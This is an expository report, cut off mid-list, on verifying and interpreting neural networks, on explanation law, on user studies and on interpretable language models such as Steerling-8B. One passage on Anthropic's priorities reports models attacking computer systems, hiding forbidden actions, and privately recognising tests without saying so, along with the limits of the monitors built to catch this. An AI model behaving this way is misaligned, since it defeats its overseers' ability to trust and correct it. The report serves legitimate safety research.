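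The researchers proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never if it is close and on a collision course. These proofs cover every combination of readings in the stated range, while simulated flights can test only some encounters.

The method relies on the simplicity of each unit, which adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it isn't. A unit is therefore either on or off. Once the state of every unit is known, the network is just a weighted sum, and standard algorithms can check whether any input breaks the rule. Consider a network with two units whose output is

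$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$$

To prove that the output never exceeds 1, it is enough to check four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | $x \le 0$ | 0 |
| On | Off | $0 < x \le 1$ | $x$ |
| On | On | $x > 1$ | 1 |
| Off | On | Never | – |

Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex eliminates most of these cases by leaving the units' states open and splitting the problem only when necessary. But Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so verification, like the search for the best decision tree, can become very slow on large problems.

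Newer tools first calculate the range of values that each unit could receive. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit has only one possible state. When too many units remain uncertain, the tool splits the problem and calculates tighter ranges for each part. RiskSLIM and CORELS use the same strategy, called branch and bound, to find the best score and the best rule list, respectively. The ranges tend to get looser with each layer, so deeper networks usually have more uncertain units and need more splits.

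*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between such tools in July 2026. The benchmarks still included the ACAS Xu networks, but they also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and vision transformers, which process images with the attention mechanism used in language models. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark.

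Auditors usually ask narrower questions about larger networks, however. A typical question for an image classifier is whether tiny changes to one picture could alter its label, and a proof for that picture does not cover any others. The proofs also have a small gap, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as "an open problem".

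Language models are hard to verify because of their size and because some of the properties to be proved can't yet be stated exactly. An engineer can define "close and on a collision course" as limits on sensor readings, but nobody knows how to define "a request for help with fraud" as limits on the numbers that represent a text, so even unlimited computing power would not make a proof possible.

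### Reverse-engineering trained networks

Researchers also try to work out what a trained network computes. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* for networks that are small by the standards of language models. They found that TabPFNv2, a predecessor of TabPFN-3, acts as if it takes a vote among past cases, weighted by the attention each one receives at a late layer. When they made the weights equal, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%. TabICLv2 is about as accurate but acts as if it averages the past cases separately for each outcome and predicts the outcome whose average is closest to the new case.

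By the researchers' standard, these simple rules matched TabPFNv2 on 40 of 49 datasets and TabICLv2 on 43. They also predicted failures. For example, reversing the recorded outcomes of the cases that received the most attention corrupted TabPFNv2's vote. But Biloš and colleagues write that the rules "are not claims about internal computation". An auditor can learn from them how the model is likely to fail, but not how it decides two cases are similar.

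Language models are much harder to analyse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this kind of reverse engineering, states that developers almost never understand the mechanisms their models learn. One difficulty is that a single unit may respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

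A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate such mixtures. It rewrites the language model's internal numbers at one point in the network as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a list that may contain millions. It is trained to reconstruct the numbers accurately while using few features at once. Researchers then name each feature from the texts that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model bring up the bridge constantly. But the reconstruction loses information. OpenAI reported the same year that replacing GPT-4's internal numbers with an autoencoder's reconstruction made it perform like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

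Circuit tracing uses similar features to follow the steps behind a single answer. Researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each diagram also covers only one prompt, so it cannot rule out different behaviour on another.

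In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that large networks are easier to interpret than they looked, because researchers can study most units directly, without untangling them first. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treats each unit's positive and negative signals separately. He estimates that about 90% of these signals have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of units in an older model.

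Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if he is right, Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million such units, so 2% to 4% would leave roughly 65,000 to 130,000 signals unexplained. An auditor also can't predict what the units will do together just from knowing what each one responds to.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. The company's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but by December 2026 it was concentrating on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious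 reverse engineering a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons than the difficulty of a complete account. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The easiest check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

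One replacement translates a model's internal numbers into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this by training one copy of a language model to describe the numbers in words and another to recover the numbers from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not say so. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. This was necessary because the training rewards only accurate recovery of the numbers, so a description could contain false details and still be rewarded.

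Anthropic now uses monitors built on such tools, although Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Repairs are also unreliable, as the team reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By contrast, an expert who corrects the asthma term in an additive model knows exactly which predictions will change.

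### What the law requires

US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a decision, but not to use a readable model. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, whose notice rules date from the 1970s, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant did not reach the required score. But under the official commentary, it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can simply say "length of residence".

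A lender may therefore use a black box if it can identify the main reasons for each refusal, for example with SHAP. Because explanation methods can disagree, two lenders with identical models could give the same applicant different reasons.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes credit scoring and some uses in criminal justice as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires that a person be able to follow the whole calculation.

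Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 keeps the original date because it is in a different chapter, but the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so Article 86's practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had to document each model's design, size and training since 2 August 2025, but they need not explain its internal mechanisms.

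European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company could find that out by rerunning a black box with different data, and a company that had published its formula would still have to explain it in terms she could understand.

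## Experiments on how people use interpretable models

A nurse or a loan officer usually has to act after a brief look at a prediction, whereas an auditor can spend days on a model. To find out whether a readable model helps people who must decide quickly, researchers give all participants the same predictions, show only some participants how the model works, and compare the groups' decisions.

### Pricing flats with a visible model

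*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with about 3,800 people online. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. Some had a model with two inputs, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while the rest saw only its predictions.

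In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats. For each of twelve more, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. Both models made the same rounded predictions for the first ten of the twelve, so any difference between the groups on those flats came from how the researchers had presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. They reported more confidence in their model than people with the eight-input black box did in theirs, but they followed it no more closely. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary flats, where the model was more accurate than the people using it. A comparison group without a model was even less accurate.

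The last two flats tested whether people would correct the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. On the other flat, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights made larger errors than those with a black box, and people without a model made the smallest errors.

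A second experiment, with 750 people, used prices divided by ten in case New York's prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were much the same.

### The information-overload explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why seeing a model's weights might make people worse at noticing a mistake. The first is information overload, since someone busy reading the weights may not notice, for example, that a one-bedroom flat has three bathrooms.

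The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. People who knew the weights could correctly guess the model's price, which was too high, and that guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout. They guessed a lower price, which moved their own estimate in the right direction.

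In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced all twelve flats before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes. They had already looked at each flat without distraction, and the number on the screen was their own first estimate. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. People moved no further towards the visible two-input model than towards the eight-input black box.

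The fourth experiment separated the two explanations. Its 800 participants weren't asked to guess the model's prediction, so they had no guess to anchor on, but those who saw the weights again corrected the mistakes less. Anchoring on guesses therefore can't be the whole cause. Half of the participants also saw a red warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In this half, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't.

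This fits the overload account, although the experiment did not measure overload directly. The result was less clear for a second, even stranger flat, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Some difference remained for that flat, and one at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the warning may have removed only part of the harm.

The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's details until they ask for them. A scoring system that a nurse adds up by hand might have a similar benefit, because the nurse has to look at every item on the card, but these experiments did not test that.

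### Readable models against explained black boxes

The flat-pricing experiments compared a visible model with a hidden one, but in practice a black box often comes with a post-hoc explanation. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people understand readable models better than black boxes with such explanations. The participants were 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group used models that predict whether a student will fail the final year of school, and the real estate group used models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000.

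Each person used one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, with or without SHAP explanations. They had two tasks for each model:

- predict its output for a particular student or house;
- name the input that mattered most to the model overall.

On average, people did about equally well with readable models and black boxes on both tasks, and they rated the readable models as more confusing. With decision trees, many people wrongly named the question at the top of the diagram or one at the bottom as the most important input. The regression's formula should have let people calculate its output exactly, but they were relatively bad at predicting it. People may not do the arithmetic during a ten-minute survey, even if they could simulate the model in principle.

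The comparison favored the black boxes because every participant, including those given an unexplained black box, saw a ranking of the inputs by importance. Anyone who read that ranking could answer the second question without understanding anything else about the model. Some participants also misread the question and looked for the input that mattered most in the single case in front of them. The experiment therefore shows that a tree diagram or a formula added little to the ranking, but not that people understood black boxes well.

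Bell and colleagues also blame overload. In about a third of the responses, people said the system confused them. In the education study, confused people were worse at predicting the output, except when they had the black box without SHAP. But this is only a correlation, and people who find such tasks hard may be more likely to report confusion whatever they see. It is also unclear which kind of readable model is easiest to use. According to *Rules or Weights?* (2026), user studies conflict on whether rules or linear weights help people more.

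### Seeing the curves or adjusting the prediction

Additive models can be shown as curves, which might be easier to understand than a formula. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this online with 280 people, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. They could use an additive model whose average error was about 80 bikes. Some people saw its six curves before they started. Some could also adjust its predictions, while others had to accept them unchanged or do without the model.

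| | Chose to use the model | Average error (bikes) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the curves | 63.9% | 108.8 |
| Did not see the curves | 60.2% | 115.9 |
| Could adjust by up to 50 bikes | 73.9% | 109.5 |
| Could not adjust | 51.1% | 128.3 |

The ability to adjust had a clear effect. Seeing the curves had no statistically significant effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The published figures are compatible with anything from an increase in average error of about 4 bikes to a decrease of about 19. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect of the size they observed. They also showed the curves only once and did not check whether anyone had studied them.

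### Clinicians and a biased model

Amateurs guessing at prices may not know enough to use an explanation, but doctors know a great deal about their patients, so an explanation might help them reject a bad prediction. A randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the predictions they saw came from a standard AI model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

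The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. They were post-hoc explanations of an image network, so the experiment did not test interpretable models. The table sets its results beside those of an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, as reported in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

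| Diagnostic accuracy | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and explanations recovered only about 2 of them. That recovery could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did show that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a highlighted area shows only where the evidence came from, so clinicians had to work out for themselves that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

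Other experiments have been more favourable. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a study in which such explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed, and others in which they improved accuracy or made people less likely to accept a model's mistakes. In every row of the table, accuracy is slightly higher with an explanation, so explanations may help a little. The prediction itself affects accuracy much more, and can raise or lower it.

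### Specialists and partly readable networks

Two experiments from 2025 tested networks designed so that people can read part of the calculation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their network compares parts of each image with parts of its training images. A user can see, for example, that the network estimated 30 weeks because the scan resembled one from a 30-week pregnancy.

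The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the network's predictions and 14.3 days with explanations as well. The last improvement was not statistically significant. All the clinicians went through the three stages in the same order, so practice may also have contributed to the improvements. The network's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians, like the people pricing flats, would usually have done better by accepting its estimate.

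Individual clinicians differed widely from the averages. One clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98% after seeing explanations, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and others less. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but Nicolson and colleagues could not use age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who would improve.

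*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes a network base its prediction on named concepts. Twelve dermatology clinicians each judged ten photographs of skin lesions, either melanomas or harmless growths. The network first estimated 22 concepts, such as whether the skin was scaly, then used them to predict whether the lesion was malignant. Clinicians who disagreed with the network about a concept could change it with a slider and see whether the prediction changed.

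Seven of the twelve clinicians used the sliders. They made 93 changes, but only 14 of these altered the network's diagnosis. The changes often made the concepts more accurate without improving the network's diagnoses. The network apparently weighted the concepts differently than a dermatologist would, and the sliders did not let clinicians correct the weights. Clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. With twelve people, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

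The same researchers also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a similar network. Seeing the concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, helped this time. With an accurate network, players chose the best move 91.0% of the time if they saw the concepts and 84.6% if they saw only the advice. With a less accurate one, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The improvement across both networks was statistically significant, but letting players correct the concepts did not significantly improve their play. Blackjack players can quickly check a card total, which may be why the concepts were more useful than in dermatology.

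### Making a decision and auditing a model

Explanations may be more useful for checking work than for doing it the first time. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested both uses with eight professionals who mark brief interruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. A neural network suggested where the interruptions were, either from the start or after the professional had finished a first pass. Sometimes the professionals also saw the network's confidence and a post-hoc account of which signals had mattered.

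When the professionals used the network to check a finished first pass, these explanations improved their median performance by about 30% compared with the same network without explanations. The professionals also took more time, and most participants preferred to have help from the start because it was faster. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result agrees with the third flat-pricing experiment, in which the harm from seeing the weights disappeared when people made their own estimates first.

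Even this was a check of individual cases. In an audit, specialists look for faults in the model itself, and none of these experiments gave them days to do that before anyone used the model. Kraft and colleagues cite surveys in which only about 5% of evaluations of explanations involved real users doing their real tasks. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found that studies with explanations or interpretable models generally did not test whether these changed clinicians' decisions.

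In the flat-pricing experiments, the researchers themselves audited the model. They designed the traps after noticing how much it added for each bathroom, a weakness they note would have been harder to find in a black box. Participants saw the same number and mostly failed to use it, but their task was to estimate a price, and nobody had asked them to look for faults.

The field cases support the same distinction. Doctors recognised the misleading asthma term in the pneumonia model, and Con Edison's engineers helped correct the manhole data. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes similar edits to an EBM that predicts lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground during an earthquake. Engineers change only the curves for inputs whose physical effects they understand.

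These cases show that specialists can find and repair faults in readable models, but not how often they succeed. People write about the faults they found, and the cases had no comparison group using a black box with SHAP. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in both kinds of model, giving specialists several days with each, and counting the faults they found and the sound parts they wrongly changed.

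## Language models trained to be interpretable

A specialist can read an additive model curve by curve, but nobody can read a language model that way. Some researchers therefore change how they train the network, instead of reverse-engineering an ordinary one afterwards. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey these attempts. They require that the readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing a part directly changes the answer. They sort the designs into five families:

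- *Functional transparency* builds a model from operations with a clear mathematical meaning, such as the separate curves of an additive model.
- *Concept alignment* ties a model's internal values to ideas that people can name.
- *Representational decomposability* keeps different meanings apart inside the model, for example by giving each word several fixed "senses" and adding them up.
- *Explicit modularization* divides the model into specialised modules and lets a router choose which ones process each input.
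- *Latent sparsity induction* keeps the standard design but pushes most connections or signals to zero during training.

All five restrict what a model can learn or make it harder to train, and researchers have tested most of the designs only at small or moderate scale. Two experiments show these drawbacks in detail. The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B with concept alignment, and OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers.

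### How Steerling-8B divides a prediction

Steerling builds on the concept bottleneck, the design that dermatology clinicians tried out with 22 named concepts. In the strict version, the last step uses only the concepts. If the list omits something relevant, such as a lesion's colour, the network can't use it and becomes less accurate. Hybrid versions add a side channel for everything the list leaves out. This recovers accuracy, but the network may then do much of its computation in the side channel, where nobody can read it.

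A language model would need concepts for almost everything people write about. In February 2026, Guide Labs, which sells this approach, released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights and about 33,000 named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical paper, describes it as a diffusion language model, which fills in blanked-out tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one.

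Most of Steerling is an ordinary transformer. For each position in the text, it produces a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers that a standard model would convert directly into predictions. Steerling first splits this list into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from the known concepts. Each concept has its own fixed list of 4,096 numbers, and the network gives it a strength between 0 and 1 at each position. $\hat{k}$ is the sum of these lists, each multiplied by its concept's strength. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is calculated the same way from about 100,000 unknown concepts, which are unnamed and which the model developed during training. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains.

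To score a possible token $y$, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed list of weights $W_y$ and adds up the products. The score therefore splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. Suppose the model is filling in the last word of "After the meal we had ice ...". The score for "cream" might break down like this:

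| Part | Strength | Effect at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: desserts | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Known concept: restaurants | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All unknown concepts | | | 1.2 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 |
| Total score | | | 5.5 |

Removing the desserts contribution at this last step lowers the score by exactly 3.6, to 1.9. The score is a sum of contributions, as in an additive model, but each contribution comes from a concept instead of a measurement. Probabilities don't add up this way, because the probability of "cream" also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

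An exact sum is easy to achieve, because the residual is by definition the difference between $h$ and the other two parts. The parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. The company's paper acknowledges that the sum could be exact but practically vacuous if the residual did most of the work. Guide Labs therefore trained Steerling with several additional pressures:

1. The model incurs a penalty when it fails to detect the known concepts in a passage.
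2. The unknown concepts learn to reproduce whatever the known ones leave out.
3. Another penalty discourages the known and unknown parts from carrying the same information.
4. Training randomly drops parts of the residual, so that the model cannot rely on it.

In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position. A single token can therefore have up to 160 terms, far more than a point score has but few enough to list.

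### Where the concepts come from

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so it used language models to make one. A language model attached short descriptive tags to 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program then grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. The company discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list had 33,732 entries, including 126 labels for matters such as tone. A smaller model then used the list to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

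A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, so the company tested the names on people. Nine participants saw lists of the words most strongly associated with 100 of the concepts. In 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that the words were incoherent. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

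| Origin of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The language model named these concepts at least as well as people did. But the test covered only about one concept in a thousand, and it checked the names only against the training passages. To check whether Steerling also uses the concepts in the sense their names suggest, Guide Labs listed the tokens that each concept makes most likely and asked a language model to rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that the tokens mostly match the name and 3 means that many are off-topic.

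### Whether the cost grows with scale

The company also trained many smaller models to find out whether the concept layer hurts performance more as models grow. It used two designs, an ordinary next-token model and a diffusion model, and trained each with and without the layer at four levels of compute. It then fitted curves showing how the lowest achievable loss fell as compute increased.

Ten times as much computing reduced the loss by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it in the ordinary design, and by 11% and 15% in the diffusion design. If these rates held, models with the layer would eventually overtake those without it, but the paper says the improvement looks steep because the smallest models with the layer do unusually badly. The list of concepts is the same size in every model, so the layer takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling.

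These runs show no sign that the concept layer hurts performance more as computing increases, but they covered a narrower range than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes three orders of magnitude of computing, but the largest run with the concept layer used only 31 times as much as the smallest. Steerling used about 250 times as much computing as the largest of these runs, and the comparison includes no model of its size without the layer. A curve fitted to the small diffusion models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling. Its actual loss was 2.72, which means it gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than the curve predicted.

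Guide Labs tracked four measures of interpretability across the same runs:

- *Concept loss* measures mistakes in detecting the known concepts.
- *Dependence* measures the overlap between the known and unknown parts. (The paper calls it the concept independence loss.)
- *Concept contribution* is the share of the score that comes from known and unknown concepts instead of the residual.
- *Alignment* is the rating of how well each concept's name matches the tokens it favours.

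Lower is better for the first two measures, and higher is better for the other two. All four improved with more compute. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation between runs that the fitted curves explained, and compares Steerling with the prediction from the small diffusion models.

| Measure | $R^2$, ordinary | $R^2$, diffusion | Predicted for Steerling | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
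| Concept loss | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence | 0.51 | 0.73 | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.63 | 0.52 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Alignment | 0.56 | 0.64 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The curves fit modestly, leaving between 27% and 50% of the variation unexplained. The predictions were still fairly close, but Steerling was not simply a larger copy of the small models, because the company changed the training before taking the final measurements to reduce both the dependence and the role of the residual. Even with this change, concept contribution fell short of its prediction.

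A low concept loss is easy to misread. Nearly all of the 33,732 labels are absent from any given passage, so a model can achieve a low loss by rarely predicting that a concept is present. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a clearer measure, an AUC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts in held-out text.

Concept contribution counts known and unknown concepts together, so a model that used only unknown concepts would reach 100%. It also adds up the sizes of contributions regardless of their sign. Suppose the known concepts add 10 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1. Concept contribution is then 19/20, or 95%, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

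The evidence on how much the residual matters is mixed. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the company trained trial models without a residual, they were so much less capable that it kept the residual.

### Benchmark results

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% lower in relative terms than the other models' average of 57.8%. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

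| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 54.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 67.3% |

Steerling's lead over the two weakest models comes entirely from GSM8K. Its score on that test rose from 14% to 44% during mid-training, a shorter second stage for which the company added mathematical text. The models differ in training data, design and computing, so the table cannot isolate the concept layer's effect on the scores. It does show that a model with such a layer can be about as capable as some ordinary models from a few years earlier.

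### Problems during training

Interpretability improved from smaller runs to larger ones, but not steadily within Steerling's training. Dependence stayed low for most of the first stage and then rose sharply in the final third. The small trials had shown no sign of this rise. Guide Labs traced it to two changes that happened to coincide. Training was blanking out more and more of the text and replacing fewer of the model's guesses about concepts with the correct labels.

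This kind of entanglement can mislead an auditor. If an unnamed concept also carries information about money, the contribution of "finance" will not accurately show how much the topic of money influenced the answer. Changes to the second stage of training reduced the dependence by 19%.

The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell by about a quarter from its peak, which the company blames on the heavy blanking. The score recovered during mid-training.

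The other main problem was steering, which means strengthening a concept to make the model write about it. The program does this by adding the concept's list of numbers to the hidden state in several of the transformer's layers. After the first stage, about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however much the program strengthened them. Training had not included steering, so Guide Labs added four short phases of steering practice to mid-training.

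A language model then gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the intended concept appeared and one for how well the text read. The last column combines the two scores in a way that penalises a low score on either.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, first stage | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, first stage | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
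| Steering, first stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Practice helped, but steering still did no better overall than describing the concept in the prompt. It produced more of the concept but worse prose. Steering also cannot be as predictable as one would expect from the exact sum, because the added numbers pass through later transformer layers before they reach the sum.

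### What stays hidden in Steerling

The network that determines which concepts are active is still a black box. The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling's weights, and nearly all the rest are in a transformer that is no easier to interpret than any other. The company says in its paper that it does not claim people can understand the entire model.

In one of its examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling recommends diversifying. The concepts that contributed most were "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". The list shows what the answer is about, but not why the model recommended diversifying, since the opposite advice might have produced much the same list. In the fall score, by contrast, a nurse can trace every point to a question about the patient.

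A concept can also encode more information than its name suggests, a problem called leakage. The paper gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. The sum would correctly show how much the concept affected the score, but an auditor looking for sex discrimination would see only "sports". Steerling's training discourages leakage but doesn't rule it out.

Steerling can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble an answer. The technical paper claims only that the model represents the passages and the answer similarly, and a passage could be similar without having influenced the answer. The release announcement makes a stronger claim, describing the passages as the training data that "drove the output".

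Steerling's final step is therefore decomposable, but the steps before it are opaque, as in the mammogram model AsymMirai. To make the earlier steps readable, researchers would have to simplify the transformer itself.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, each unit is less able to combine unrelated functions.

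The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The search fixed as many units as possible at their average values, so they could no longer respond to the input, while keeping the loss on the task at a low target level. At that level, the circuit gives the right answer a typical probability of about 86%.

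The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss on their training data. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model's performance on the task collapsed.

### How one circuit closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that begins with a double quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for single marks. To finish the line `print("hello`, a model therefore has to remember which mark came first. One sparse model does this as follows:

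1. In the first layer, a "quote detector" unit becomes positive at an opening mark of either kind.
2. In the same layer, a "quote type" unit becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
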